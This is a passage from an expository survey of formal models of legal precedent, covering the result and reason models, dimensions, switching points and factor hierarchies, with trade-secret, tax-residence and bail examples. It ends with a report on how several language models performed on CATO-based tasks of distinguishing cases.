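To prove this, suppose that a precedent won by *s* has no relevant differences from the new case, but the court decides for the other side for some reason *Q* ⊆ *T*. The decision ranks *Q* above *S*, but the precedent ranks *S* above *Q*, because *S* contains *R* and *Q* lies within *L*. This makes the case base inconsistent, so the court must decide for *s*. Now suppose that every precedent won by *s* has a relevant difference. The court can then decide for the other side and give all of *T* as its reason. That decision would contradict a precedent only if *R* ⊆ *S* and *T* ⊆ *L*, but then the precedent would have no relevant differences, contrary to the assumption.

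For the trade-secret example, the full check is:

| Precedent | In the winner's reason, but missing now | For the other side, and new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plaintiff won) | deception | reverse-engineerability |
| 2 (defendant won) | obtainable elsewhere | security measures |

An auditor can do this by hand, because each row only requires crossing items off two short lists, with no weights or similarity scores to trust. The auditor needs only one precedent with an empty row to confirm that an outcome is forced. Confirming that a case is open takes longer, because the auditor must check that every precedent's row has at least one entry. But van Woerkom shows that the auditor can skip any decided case whose outcome other precedents already force, since it adds nothing. The remaining cases are *landmark cases*, and some of van Woerkom's data sets have thousands of cases but only a few handfuls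 of landmarks.

The losing party can also use the entries to see what to dispute. A defendant bound by precedent 1 might deny having deceived anyone, or argue that the court's reason included the security measures. The check can't settle those arguments, because the factors and the reasons are inputs to it.

When a case is open, we can't say which of two precedents with opposite winners is closer to it without counting or weighing factors. Prakken proves that neither precedent's set of differences from the new case can contain the other's, unless one is empty. In fact the sets never overlap, because a plaintiff's factor is a difference from a plaintiff's win only if the new case lacks it, and a difference from a defendant's win only if the new case has it. Counting wouldn't help here, since there are two differences on each side.

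The check also handles inconsistent case bases better than the definition behind it, which matters because real courts contradict one another. If a case base already contains a contradiction, no new decision can make it consistent. The reason model's definition then implies that every outcome is forced for both sides, even in cases unrelated to the contradiction. The result model doesn't have this problem, and Prakken's test agrees with the result model even when the case base is inconsistent.

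Van Woerkom shows that the same program can handle both the reason model and the result model. Converting a reason-model case for the result model means deleting every winning factor that isn't part of the reason. Precedent 1 then has deception on the winning side, and outside availability and disclosure on the losing side. The converted case base is consistent exactly when the original is.

### When a factor is missing

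A blank cell in the table for Prakken's example could mean either "false" or "unknown". Adding negated factors can separate the two. If the plaintiff definitely took no security measures, and this helps the defendant, the encoder adds "no security measures" as a factor for the defendant. If nobody knows whether the plaintiff took any, the encoder adds nothing.

Under the result model, adding the negation of a missing factor for the other side doesn't change which outcomes are forced. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent took security measures and won, and the new plaintiff took none. The missing factor is already a relevant difference between the cases, so adding its negation for the defendant is redundant. Prakken proves that this holds whichever factors the encoder negates, provided that the encoder treats the precedents and the new case alike.

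It can matter under the reason model. Prakken's counterexample uses only two factors, *p*₁ and *p*₂, both for the plaintiff. Both are present in the precedent, where the plaintiff won and the reason is *p*₁ alone. The new case has only *p*₁.

- If nobody knows whether *p*₂ holds, there is no relevant difference. The plaintiff must win.
- If *p*₂ is false and this counts for the defendant, the new case has the extra factor ¬*p*₂ (not *p*₂). The precedent doesn't have it, because *p*₂ was true there. This is a relevant difference, so the court may decide either way.

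The result makes sense if *p*₁ is deception and *p*₂ is security measures. The earlier court found deception sufficient for a company that had protected its secret, but didn't say what should happen to a careless one.

The example also shows that when we convert cases for the result model, we have to add the negations before deleting anything. If we first delete *p*₂ from the precedent because it wasn't part of the reason, and then add negations for everything missing, the precedent wrongly acquires ¬*p*₂ and the plaintiff must win again.

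The encoder must also decide which factors count for the other side when they are absent. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion to decide this separately for each factor. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley set a stricter standard, including a negated factor only if judges had said that the absence helped the opponent. By this standard, CATO has a factor for taking no security measures but none for making no disclosures, because its developers found no judge who had treated that as a strength. Bench-Capon and Atkinson prefer not to call such factors negations. They observe that many CATO cases have neither of the two security factors, since a company may have done too much to count as careless and too little to earn credit.

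Van Woerkom's version of the result model marks each factor as true, false or unknown. For a precedent to force a win for *s* in a new case, every factor for *s* that was true in the precedent must be true in the new case, and every factor against *s* that was false in the precedent must be false in the new case. An unknown can therefore prevent a precedent from binding, but once an outcome is forced, filling in more unknowns cannot undo it. That is useful when the facts of a case are still coming in.

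The drawback of this version is that if a factor is unknown in the precedent, the precedent applies whether or not that factor is present in the new case. Suppose a plaintiff won because of deception, and the court had no information about whether the product was reverse-engineerable. A defendant in a later deception case who proves that the product was reverse-engineerable would still lose, since van Woerkom takes the earlier decision to mean that the known facts were enough. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat unmentioned factors as absent, which would let the defendant distinguish the precedent. That seems closer to what courts do, because they often distinguish a case by a fact that the earlier court had no occasion to consider.

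Unknowns can also hide what Van Woerkom calls an "inconsistency waiting to happen". Suppose *p* and *q* favor the plaintiff, and *r* and *s* favor the defendant. One court decides that *p* outweighs *r* without knowing whether *q* or *s* is true, and another decides that *s* outweighs *q* without knowing whether *p* or *r* is true. These decisions don't contradict each other, but the first case in which *p* and *s* are both true will be forced for both sides.

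### How many cases a precedent settles

Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015), in *Factors, Issues and Values*, compare the 67,108,864 possible combinations of CATO's factors with the much smaller number of cases in actual case bases. CATO had 148 cases, the prediction program IBP expanded that set to 186, and AGATHA, another program for trade-secret cases, used 32.

We don't need a precedent for every comparison, because each precedent settles many fact situations. If a precedent's reason has *k* factors and the losing side had *m*, the winner's other 13 − *k* factors can be present or absent in the new case, and so can the loser's *m* factors. The precedent therefore settles 2^(13 − *k* + *m*) fact situations. Precedent 1 has *k* = 2 and *m* = 2 under the result model, so it settles 2¹³ = 8,192. With deception alone as the reason, it settles 16,384. A precedent is most useful when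 its reason is short and the losing side had many factors. If one factor outweighed all 13 on the other side, that decision would settle half of all possible cases.

Ordinary precedents settle much less. If each of CATO's 148 cases settled 8,192 fact situations and none overlapped, together they would cover about 1.8% of all possible fact situations. Each new factor for the losing side halves a precedent's share, because the precedent doesn't bind when that factor is present, while new factors for the winning side leave the share unchanged. Precedent 1 settles one in eight fact situations when there are six factors, and one in 8,192 when there are 26. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude that it is unrealistic to expect enough precedents for the result model to give much guidance.

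The percentages overstate the problem because they count every combination equally. Most combinations contain many more factors than a typical lawsuit, and a precedent is more likely to bind when the losing side has few factors. Results from an actual case base are more informative. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a program modeled on HYPO answered 136 of 186 trade-secret cases and got 127 of those 136 right (93.4%). HYPO can cite a precedent for a side even if the new case matches or exceeds the precedent's strength for that side on only one dimension, so a program limited to forced outcomes would probably have left more than 50 cases open. Tossing a coin in the 50 unanswered cases would have raised the number of correct answers to about 152, but a court that has to decide such cases must also give reasons.

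## Recording degrees as well as presence

Precedents can also bind later cases on features that come in degrees, provided we know which direction favors which side. Prakken, adapting definitions by Horty, treats a dimension as a set of values with two orderings, one for each side. We write *v* ≤ₛ *w* when *w* favors side *s* at least as much as *v* does. The two orderings are opposites, so if 20 disclosures favor the defendant more than 10 do, they favor the plaintiff less. A fact situation *F* assigns a value *F*(*d*) to every dimension *d*.

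Under the dimensional result model, the case base forces a win for *s* if *s* won a precedent with facts *X* such that

*X*(*d*) ≤ₛ *F*(*d*) for every dimension *d*.

In other words, the new case must be at least as good for the earlier winner on every dimension. Nobody has to say how much better one value is than another, or how to trade months against income. Prakken proves that if every dimension has only two values, the model forces the same outcomes as the result model for factors.

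Recording degrees gives cases more ways to differ. Prakken adds degrees to two features of his trade-secret example. In precedent 1, which the plaintiff won, the company restricted entry by visitors and disclosed its secret to 10 outsiders. In the new case, the company only took the weaker measure of controlling access to its premises, and it told 20 outsiders. When we encoded these cases as factors, both had security measures and disclosures, and the only relevant differences were that the new case lacked deception and its product was reverse-engineerable. Degrees add two more, the weaker security and the extra disclosures. (Prakken's own list is shorter, but his definition gives all four.) Precedent 2, which the defendant won, had minimal security and 5 disclosures. It still has two relevant differences from the new case, because the extra disclosures only help the defendant. Recording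 degrees can therefore stop a precedent from binding, which lowers coverage but removes some contradictions between decided cases.

### A stay abroad and a share of income

Much of the debate about dimensions uses an example from tax law that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor introduced in 1998. A taxpayer lives abroad for a while, and a court has to decide whether this changed their tax residence. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favor a change.

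| | Months abroad | Income earned abroad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 30 | 60% | change |
| New case | 24 | 75% | ? |

The result model leaves the new case open, because the stay is shorter than in the precedent. A stay of 29 months would leave it open too, even if the taxpayer had earned all their income abroad.

Suppose the earlier court ruled that 12 months is enough for someone who earns 60% of their income abroad. If the encoder records that rule with the precedent, we compare the new case with 12 months and 60% instead of with the earlier taxpayer's own figures. The new case exceeds both, so the court must find a change.

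A yes-or-no factor leads to the same verdict. "The taxpayer stayed abroad for at least 18 months" is true in both cases, so the two stays become identical. The new taxpayer also has the larger foreign income, so the new case supports a change at least as strongly as the earlier one, wherever the encoder sets the income cutoff. But the verdict depends on the cutoff for the stay, because any cutoff from 25 to 30 months separates the two stays and leaves the case open again.

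If the earlier court announced the 12-month standard, a later court would probably accept a change of residence. The new taxpayer stayed twice as long as the standard requires and is stronger on the only other dimension. A judge who ruled against a change would have to explain why 6 months fewer matters when the earlier court had said that 18 months fewer would not. Without an announced standard, leaving the case open is more sensible, because no court has decided whether 15 percentage points of income make up for a stay 6 months shorter. The 18-month factor forces a change whether or not the court announced a standard, so it can settle a question that no court has considered.

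### How the reason model collapses

Horty showed in 2019 that the most natural way of extending the reason model to dimensions forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model. Extended this way, the reason model has trouble handling the 12-month standard, even though its purpose is to record what the court considered sufficient.

The reasons in this version compare a value with a reference point. "The stay was at least 12 months" is a reason for a change, and "the stay was at most 24 months" is a reason against one. As before, each decision ranks the court's reason above every reason for the losing side that was true in that case. The collapse then happens as follows:

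1. The precedent ranks "at least 12 months" above every reason against a change that was true of the earlier taxpayer, such as "at most 30 months" or "at most 60% of income".
2. The judge in the new case wants to rule against a change and gives the reason "at most 24 months", which is true of the new taxpayer.
3. This reason was false in the precedent, where the stay was 30 months. The precedent therefore doesn't rank "at least 12 months" above it.
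4. The new decision ranks "at most 24 months" above "at least 12 months". No earlier decision ranks them the other way, so the case base remains consistent and the judge is free to rule against a change.

The same move works for any number of precedents and dimensions. Suppose the new case is weaker for a change than each precedent that found a change on at least one dimension. The judge can pick one such dimension for each precedent and cite the new case's values on all of them as a single reason. That reason was false in every precedent, so none of them outranks it. The reason model therefore forces a change only when some precedent is no stronger than the new case on any dimension, which is also when the result model forces one.

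The other model also forces every outcome that the result model forces. If a new case is at least as strong as a precedent on every dimension, every reason against a change that holds in the new case also held in the precedent, and the precedent's own reason already outranks them. The two models therefore agree on every case when the case base is consistent.

Say the reason recorded for precedent 1 is deception alone. With plain factors, a later judge who faces deception without security measures can't cite the weakness of the plaintiff's position as a reason for the defendant, because a factor for the plaintiff never supports the defendant. Horty shows that if we convert the plaintiff's factors into a single dimension, the judge can argue for the defendant that they are "no stronger than deception alone", and the precedent no longer binds the judge.

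The collapse removes a distinction that common-law lawyers care about, between the *ratio decidendi* of a case and *obiter dicta*. The *ratio* is the ground on which the court decided the case, and it binds later courts, while *obiter dicta* are remarks that the decision didn't depend on. After the collapse, a precedent whose recorded reason is "at least 12 months" forces the same outcomes as one whose recorded reason is "at least 30 months". An encoder could spend hours finding the right threshold in the opinion without changing any forced outcome. The threshold still affects which reasons a later court may give, but the court can always find another reason for the verdict it prefers.

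Not everyone considers this a defect. *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, discusses Horty's original figures, in which one court found a change after 36 months because the stay was longer than a year. A second court then found no change after 18 months because the stay was shorter than two years. Horty accepts the second ruling as consistent with the first, but Adam Rigoni objects that it defies the first court's reason. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say that Rigoni treats the one-year standard as ratio and Horty treats it as obiter. Horty's reading has some merit, since the first court was considering a three-year stay and didn't need to decide about shorter ones.

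They also suggest a middle position, in which the first case conclusively establishes a change for stays longer than 36 months but creates only a presumption of change for stays between 12 and 36 months. In the example with 30 months and 60%, the new taxpayer's 24-month stay would create only a presumption. A system that takes this approach has to store both the threshold and the actual length of the stay.

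### Three ways to restore the difference

Horty suggests restricting the reasons that a later judge may give, for example by requiring the judge to use a different dimension from any earlier rule that applies to the case and favors the other side. The 12-month rule applies to the new taxpayer and concerns the length of the stay, so the judge must argue from income. But "at most 75% of income" was also true of the earlier taxpayer, who earned 60% abroad, so the precedent already outranks it and the judge must find a change. If the new taxpayer had earned only 50% abroad, the judge could cite that and rule the other way.

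The other restriction allows only acceptable reasons, such as those whose reference points are salient values. If whole years are salient, the judge may still cite "at most 24 months", and the case remains open. A 25-month stay would force a change, because the shortest whole-year limit that covers it is 36 months, and "at most 36 months" was true in the precedent. Someone therefore has to list the salient values, and the choice of values can affect how a case is decided.

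Horty later revised the model in *Modifying the reason model* (2020), and the revised version no longer coincides with the result model. It still requires the encoder to find a reference value for each reason in a decision and the side that value favors. Prakken warns that this information may be hard to identify in actual opinions. For example, a judge may write only that the taxpayer was away "for a considerable time", without giving a number.

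Rigoni's repair, in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, gives each dimension a *switching point*, where it switches from favoring one side to favoring the other. The switching point can be a range of neutral values. In Prakken's illustration, a stay of 18 months or more favors a change, a stay of 6 months or less counts against one, and anything in between is neutral. For income, the two cutoffs are 60% and 30%. Each value outside the neutral range then works like a factor with a strength. This prevents the collapse because a 24-month stay favors only a change, so a judge can't cite its shortness against one.

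These switching points also let a precedent bind a case that is weaker on two dimensions. Suppose a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad, earned 75% of their income there and kept a house at home, and the court found a change because the stay was at least 24 months. A second taxpayer spent 27 months abroad, earned 50% there and also kept a house. The court must again find a change, because 27 months exceeds 24, earning 50% abroad favors neither side, and the earlier court ranked a stay of at least 24 months above keeping the house. If the second taxpayer had earned only 30% abroad, that would be a new reason against a change, and the court would be free to decide either way.

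The encoder has to fix these switching points for every dimension before looking at any case. This is difficult because whether 60% of income favors a change may well depend on whether the taxpayer was away for three months or three years. Prakken cites Rissland and Ashley's view that the judge in a case, rather than the person building the system, should decide which side a value favors. The illustrative cutoffs also conflict with the 12-month standard. They make 12 months neutral, so the encoder can't record it as a reason for a change and has to record 18 months instead or move the switching point.

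The third repair, which Prakken adapts from Rigoni's ideas, needs no switching points. Each precedent gets a *complete rule*, which assigns every dimension a value no more favorable to the winner than the actual value in the case. A new case must be decided the same way if it is at least as favorable to that side as the rule on every dimension. The tax precedent gets the rule "12 months and 60%", so the new case must also be decided for change.

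Of the three repairs, this one is probably the easiest to apply. The encoder needs to know only which direction favors which side, which is usually obvious, and what standards the court announced. If the court announced none, the encoder can use the actual value, and the case is then treated as it would be in the result model. It is harder to give every case a value on every dimension, which this repair also requires. If a court later decides that keeping a house matters, someone has to go back through the older cases and find out who kept one.

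Prakken's own model avoids some of this work by also allowing incomplete rules, which leave some dimensions out. If the rule is just "12 months", income doesn't matter, and the rule has the same effect as "12 months and 0%". A taxpayer with 24 months and 50% must then get the same verdict as the earlier one, despite being in a weaker position on both dimensions. A judge might reasonably want to treat the low income as an exception, but *Comparing Alternative Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* points out that the obvious ways of allowing exceptions don't help much. If the judge may cite only income figures below the precedent's 60%, the rule has the same effect as the complete one. If the judge may cite any income figure, he or she could use even 75% as an excuse not to follow the precedent.

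The table shows how each option treats the tax precedent. The last column gives its coverage if stays run from 0 to 60 months and income is a whole percentage, which makes 6,161 possible cases.

| What the encoder stores | 24 months, 75% | 24 months, 50% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts alone (result model) | open | open | 21% |
| The reason "at least 12 months", in the model that collapses | open | open | 21% |
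| The same reason, but later judges must use another dimension | change | open | 33% |
| Switching points as above, with the reason "at least 18 months" | change | change | 49% |
| The complete rule "12 months and 60%" | change | open | 33% |
| The rule "12 months" | change | change | 80% |

The last row shows a risk of encoding cases quickly. A single sentence in an opinion settles four-fifths of all possible cases if the encoder reads it as ruling that income is irrelevant, but only a third if they read it as a ruling about people who earn at least 60% abroad.

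Courts that announce standards also have to avoid contradicting one another. Suppose one precedent found a change under the rule "12 months and 60%", and another found no change under the rule "8 months and 60%". A taxpayer with 15 months and 60% must then get a change. If the court justifies this by saying that 7 months suffices, both verdicts will apply to the next taxpayer with 8 months and 60%. Any standard from 9 to 15 months avoids the problem. Prakken therefore requires courts to choose rules that keep the case base consistent. This requirement assumes that the case base was consistent to begin with, which Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, considers unrealistic outside the law, for example when a child-care robot learns from the decisions of parents in several families.

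### Degrees before precedent

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023), in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, consider all of these repairs unnecessary. In their view, degrees should be handled when factors are ascribed, and precedent should then work on factors alone. The taxpayer's 24-month absence is a fact, but treating it as a reason to find a change is a legal judgment, made as part of factor ascription. A factor always favors the same side, whereas a 12-month stay might favor a change for someone who earns nearly everything abroad and count against one for someone who earns very little there. They add that the law ignores trifles. In CATO, for instance, a hundred disclosures to outsiders help the defendant no more than a dozen do.

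A cutoff on one dimension can't express a trade-off between two. They therefore define factors over both dimensions at once. If we plot length of stay against share of income, each factor occupies an area of the plot. One factor might be "enough foreign income, given the length of the stay". Very short stays, very long stays, very low shares of income and very high shares each get their own factor, which makes six in total. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* describes a similar factor in trade-secret law, which combines the time and money a defendant saved by using the secret.

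In 2017 Bench-Capon and Atkinson sketched what the boundary of such an area might look like. Nobody qualifies for a change with less than 12 months abroad or less than 25% of income earned there. The required share of foreign income falls steeply between 12 and 18 months, then more gently until 30 months. The new taxpayer, who earned 75% of their income abroad and stayed 24 months, qualifies under any boundary with this shape. The required share has to fall from 100% at month 12 to 25% at month 30, and since it falls faster in the first 6 of those months, it must be below 75% by month 18.

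But somebody has to draw that boundary. The single precedent shows only that a taxpayer with a stay of at least 30 months and at least 60% foreign income has enough foreign income for the length of the stay. The new case lies outside that area, so the parties have to argue over whether the factor applies. The result model leads to the same outcome for the same reason. If the earlier court announced a 12-month standard, the encoder also has to decide whether that standard binds later courts on where the boundary lies. Horty and Rigoni disagree about this. Moving degrees to the earlier step simplifies the later one, but the hard questions about the tax example remain.

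Prakken doesn't think his models need to handle trade-offs. They determine only what the precedents force, and lawyers weigh a shorter stay against a higher income when the precedents leave a case open.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson are right that many disputes are about ascription, or where to draw the line for a concept such as possession. In *Pierson v. Post*, Post was chasing a fox when Pierson killed it, and the court had to decide how close a hunter must come to an animal to possess it. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Adding Dimensions and Facts to ADF Representation of Legal Cases*, score closeness from 0 to 10, with 5 for hot pursuit, 8 for a mortal wound and 10 for physical possession. Their program can place the line at 10, following Justinian, at 8, following Pufendorf, or at 5 for vermin, following Judge Livingston. Post had reached 5, so he possessed the fox only on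 Livingston's view. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call decisions about where to draw such lines *ascription precedents* and distinguish them from *preference precedents*, which rank one set of factors above another.

The two views give different results in the tax example if we add a feature that counts against a change. Suppose both taxpayers kept a house at home, and the court in the new case has accepted that 75% is enough income for a 24-month stay. On Bench-Capon and Atkinson's view, the two cases now have the same factors, so the precedent forces a change. Under the dimensional result model, the new case is still open because the stay is 6 months shorter. A judge could hold that 30 months abroad outweighs keeping a house but 24 months doesn't.

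The disagreement is about whether a factor's strength still matters after the court has accepted that the factor applies. If it doesn't, the factor version is simpler and easier to check. If it does, Bench-Capon and Atkinson can add a second, stronger factor for long stays, but then someone has to anticipate which differences in strength will matter. Bench-Capon has himself objected to some models that use intermediate concepts, because different factors may establish the same concept with different strengths. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, reply that he seems to treat these concepts as dimensions in some of his examples, and that a version of the model with dimensions avoids the objection. This suggests that degrees can be useful even after a court has accepted that a factor applies.

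For most features it makes no difference who is right. Of the 20 dimensions Bench-Capon and Atkinson list for HYPO and CATO together, 14 have only two values. The other six include disclosures, security measures and the similarity of the two companies' products. A designer who wants to limit detail could record degrees for only those six.

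## Adding intermediate concepts between facts and verdict

The models described so far go straight from factors or dimensions to a verdict, but judges often decide a case in steps. Before ruling on bail, for example, a judge may decide whether the defendant is likely to reoffend. A factor hierarchy places that decision between the facts it rests on and the verdict.

The table shows a small hierarchy, simplified from an example by van Woerkom. The risk of reoffending is an intermediate concept. The other four entries in the last two columns are *base-level factors*, which come directly from the facts.

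| Concept | Factors for it | Factors against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | criminal record | high school diploma |
| Bail | history of appearing for trial, community ties | risk of reoffending |

### One precedent for the risk, another for bail

Suppose judges have decided two cases and a third comes up:

| | Precedent 1 | Precedent 2 | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | yes | no | yes |
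| High school diploma | yes | yes | yes |
| History of appearing for trial | no | yes | yes |
| Community ties | no | no | no |
| **Risk of reoffending** | low | low | ? |
| **Bail** | denied | granted | ? |

The *hierarchical result model* applies the result model to one concept at a time. The defendant in precedent 1 had both a criminal record and a diploma, and the judge found the risk low. The new defendant also has both, so precedent 1 forces a finding of low risk. In precedent 2, the judge granted bail to a low-risk defendant with a history of appearing for trial. The new defendant now fits that description, so precedent 2 forces bail. Precedent 1 contributes to this result even though the judge in that case denied bail.

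For each concept, the model uses van Woerkom's version of the result model with unknown factors. A precedent can therefore force the conclusion that a concept applies only if every factor against the concept that was absent from the precedent is known to be absent from the new case. The same rule, with the factors for and against swapped, covers the conclusion that a concept doesn't apply. Other precedents may force the presence or absence of a factor, so a program works down the hierarchy until it reaches the base-level factors, which can be established only from the facts.

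In the original model, presented in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023), a defendant's risk didn't block bail if nobody had assessed it. A later precedent that forced a finding of high risk could then undo an outcome that the case base had already forced. The rule above avoids this by requiring a finding of low risk first. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the revised models, forced outcomes remain forced when precedents or facts are added.

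An auditor has to check consistency separately for each concept, because decisions that agree on the verdict can contradict each other on an intermediate concept. For example, two judges may both grant bail to defendants with identical records but disagree about the risk those defendants pose.

Working in steps can greatly reduce the number of precedents needed. In the trade-secret hierarchy of *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, no concept has more than five factors directly below it, so 2⁵ = 32 cases are enough to settle any one concept. Fewer than 150 well-chosen precedents would settle the entire hierarchy, compared with 67 million combinations of base-level factors. But this works only if later courts can consider whether a concept applied and ignore why.

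### What happens when the hierarchy is flattened

To *flatten* a hierarchy, we remove the intermediate concepts and link each base-level factor directly to the verdict. A diploma counts against risk, and risk counts against bail, so the diploma becomes a factor for bail. A criminal record becomes a factor against bail.

The flat result model leaves the new bail case open. Precedent 2 can't force bail, because the new defendant has a criminal record and the earlier one didn't. Precedent 1 can't force a denial, because the new defendant has a history of appearing for trial. Flattening keeps only the denial of bail from precedent 1 and discards the finding that a diploma outweighs a criminal record when a judge assesses risk.

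Van Woerkom proves that if the verdict is the only concept above the base-level factors, the hierarchical model forces exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary result model. The theorem is about case bases that never had intermediate concepts, so it doesn't imply that we can delete such concepts from a case base without changing which outcomes it forces.

Some hierarchies can't be flattened into a list in which each factor always favors the same side. In a fuller version of the bail example, van Woerkom assumes that older defendants are less likely to reoffend but more likely to flee. Both risks count against bail, so greater age favors bail by lowering the risk of reoffending and opposes it by raising the risk of flight.

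A flat encoding can also require a decision that the layered encoding leaves open. Canavotto and Horty show this for the reason model with the example of a family that awards ice cream for good behavior. Emma folded her clothes, so she behaved well at home. She was inattentive in class but handed in her homework, and her parent Jo decided that she had behaved well enough at school. Jo let her have ice cream because she had behaved at home. In the flat version of this decision, folding clothes outweighs inattention. Emma's brother Max then folds his clothes and is inattentive, but doesn't hand in his homework. The flat model requires the parents to give him ice cream. The layered model leaves the case open, because Max misbehaved at school and Jo has never weighed that against good behavior at home.

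Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, attributes the problem to how the case was flattened. He argues that the recorded reason should be the clothes and the homework together, since Jo never had to weigh the clothes alone against the inattention. Canavotto and Horty reply that homework is what Jonathan Dancy calls an *enabler*. Parents expect homework to be done, so doing it is no reason for a treat, but it stops the inattention from counting against a treat. Canavotto and Horty concede that the ordinary reason model cannot record enablers. Bench-Capon's flat encoding leaves Max's case open, but he uses the hierarchy to work out that the homework belongs in the reason. An encoder may therefore need the hierarchy even if the finished encoding is flat.

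### Whether intermediate concepts should bind

The main dispute is about cases like the bail example, where only the layered encoding forces an outcome. Canavotto and Horty think the earlier decisions bind in such cases. Bench-Capon thinks they don't, and uses two trade-secret cases to illustrate the danger of treating them as binding. In Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, even though others could have reverse-engineered the information. The plaintiff in MBL v. Diekman had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won.

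These decisions are compatible when encoded as plain factors. But suppose an encoder groups reverse-engineerability and competitors' knowledge under one concept, "the information was available", and puts security measures under another, "the plaintiff protected the information". Under this encoding, protection outranks availability in Mason, which would have forced the court in MBL to find for the plaintiff. Bench-Capon attributes this conflict to differences in how strongly the same concept applies. Information that competitors already know is much more available than information they could obtain with effort.

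Bench-Capon (2024), in *Intermediate factors and precedential constraint*, argues that a layered ranking is safe only if all the factors under a concept establish it equally strongly, and that only further decisions can show this. In the family example, folding clothes and making the bed are two ways to behave at home, while inattention and interrupting the teacher are two ways to misbehave at school, which gives four comparisons. The layered ranking is premature until the parents have decided all four, and redundant afterwards because the flat precedents already cover them.

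He also questions the legal status of the concepts. Legislation names the main issues in a trade-secret case, but knowledge engineers devised most of the concepts below them, and he sees no sign that judges would acknowledge those concepts. Canavotto and Horty don't contest this for trade-secret law, but they are interested in normative reasoning more generally. They point out that families broadly agree that making one's bed counts toward a tidy room. Precedents about base-level factors also depend on agreement about which factors matter.

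The argument from strength may also undermine the flat model. Prakken and van Woerkom observe that base-level factors vary in strength too, since some ways of bribing an employee are worse than others. If a concept can't bind until courts have tested everything it groups together, the same should be true of the factor "bribery", and the flat model would then force very few decisions. Bench-Capon wants to deal with degrees when ascribing factors and ignore them afterward, so he needs a reason to treat the next layer differently. His best reason is that courts actually use many of the base-level factors.

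Prakken and van Woerkom also show that whether a precedent binds can depend on what the encoder records. Suppose Max got ice cream after folding his clothes, and the record states that his room was tidy. Emma makes her bed instead. Max's case doesn't bind hers until someone also records that her room was tidy, because no precedent establishes that making a bed is enough for a room to count as tidy. The disputed comparison between folding clothes and making a bed then becomes an explicit decision, which the parents can refuse to make.

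Their other remedy is to treat intermediate concepts as dimensions. If availability has degrees, Mason binds a later court only if the information in the new case was no more available than Mason's. In MBL, the court does not have to conclude that this condition is met, because the competitors' knowledge has no counterpart in Mason. It may therefore find for the defendant.

When concepts come in degrees, precedents can also limit a value without fixing it. In an example by van Woerkom, a 30-year-old woman with one prior offense scored 5 out of 10 for risk, and a 20-year-old man with four scored 8. If youth, being male and prior offenses all raise the score, a 25-year-old woman with two prior offenses must score between 5 and 8. Other judges set bail at $2,500 for a defendant who scored 2 and $20,000 for one who scored 9. The 25-year-old's flight risk and appearance record are no better than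 the first defendant's and no worse than the second's, so her bail must be between $2,500 and $20,000, even though nobody has settled her exact score.

Van Woerkom regards the hierarchy as a claim about what matters. The bail hierarchy encodes the assumption that a judge setting bail needs to know whether the defendant is a risk, but not why. If the reasons matter too, the encoder should link them directly to bail. This seems a sensible test. Later judges can follow a separate finding about risk when a judge has made one, but a grouping of factors that an engineer made for convenience is safer as an aid to explanation.

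Bench-Capon wants to keep hierarchies for that purpose. Without them, the explanation of MBL is that competitors' knowledge outweighed security measures. With them, a program can explain that the court had to decide whether the protection was sufficient given how available the information was. He also suggests storing each factor with a short description of the facts behind it, such as the date the defendant signed an agreement.

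### Emphasizing and downplaying a difference

Hierarchies also help lawyers argue about whether a difference between two cases matters, and CATO used them to teach this skill. Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In the new case, the defendant signed nothing but knew the information was confidential. In Bench-Capon's version of the hierarchy, the signature supports "written agreement" and the knowledge supports "verbal agreement". Both concepts support "notice of confidentiality".

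The defendant can *emphasize* the missing signature, because nothing in the new case supports a written agreement. The plaintiff can *downplay* it, because the defendant had notice of confidentiality in both cases. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) calls a difference *significant* if one side can emphasize it and the other can't downplay it at any level of the hierarchy. The missing signature would be significant if the defendant hadn't known that the information was confidential and no other factor supported notice.

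Their definitions also distinguish strong links from weak ones. A factor's support for a concept fails if any link between them is weak and the same case contains an opposing factor whose links to that concept are all strong. For example, suppose the link from the defendant's knowledge to a verbal agreement were weak, and the plaintiff had waived confidentiality, a factor with strong links against notice. The plaintiff could then no longer use the defendant's knowledge to downplay the missing signature.

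An argument that downplays a difference between cases can follow the rules and still lose. The plaintiff in MBL could point out that the information in Mason was also available, through reverse engineering. CATO would allow this argument, but a judge could reasonably answer that competitors' actual knowledge is far worse for the plaintiff.

### Language models on the same task

Zhang and colleagues used these definitions to test six language models from 2025. They generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four of CATO's factors in each case. A symbolic solver, which applies the definitions mechanically, computed the correct answers. The models received the factors already encoded, along with the hierarchy for the two tasks that needed it.

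All six models scored 100% on the first task, listing the differences that might make a precedent a poor match. The second task was to judge whether a given difference could be emphasized and whether it could be downplayed. The five models trained to reason at length before answering scored from 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5). On the third task, finding all the significant differences, they scored from 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34% (the reasoning version of Qwen3). The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 without this kind of reasoning, scored 30% on the second task and 0% on the third.

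In the third task, one mistake made the whole list wrong, but this strictness probably doesn't explain the entire drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences. If GPT-5 had judged each difference with 92% accuracy and its errors had been independent, it would have produced a perfect list at least 51% of the time, but no model did so more than 34% of the time. The researchers tailored the cases to each task, so those in the third may have been harder. In one example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b overlooked a factor that supported the same issue by another route, and wrongly called a difference significant.

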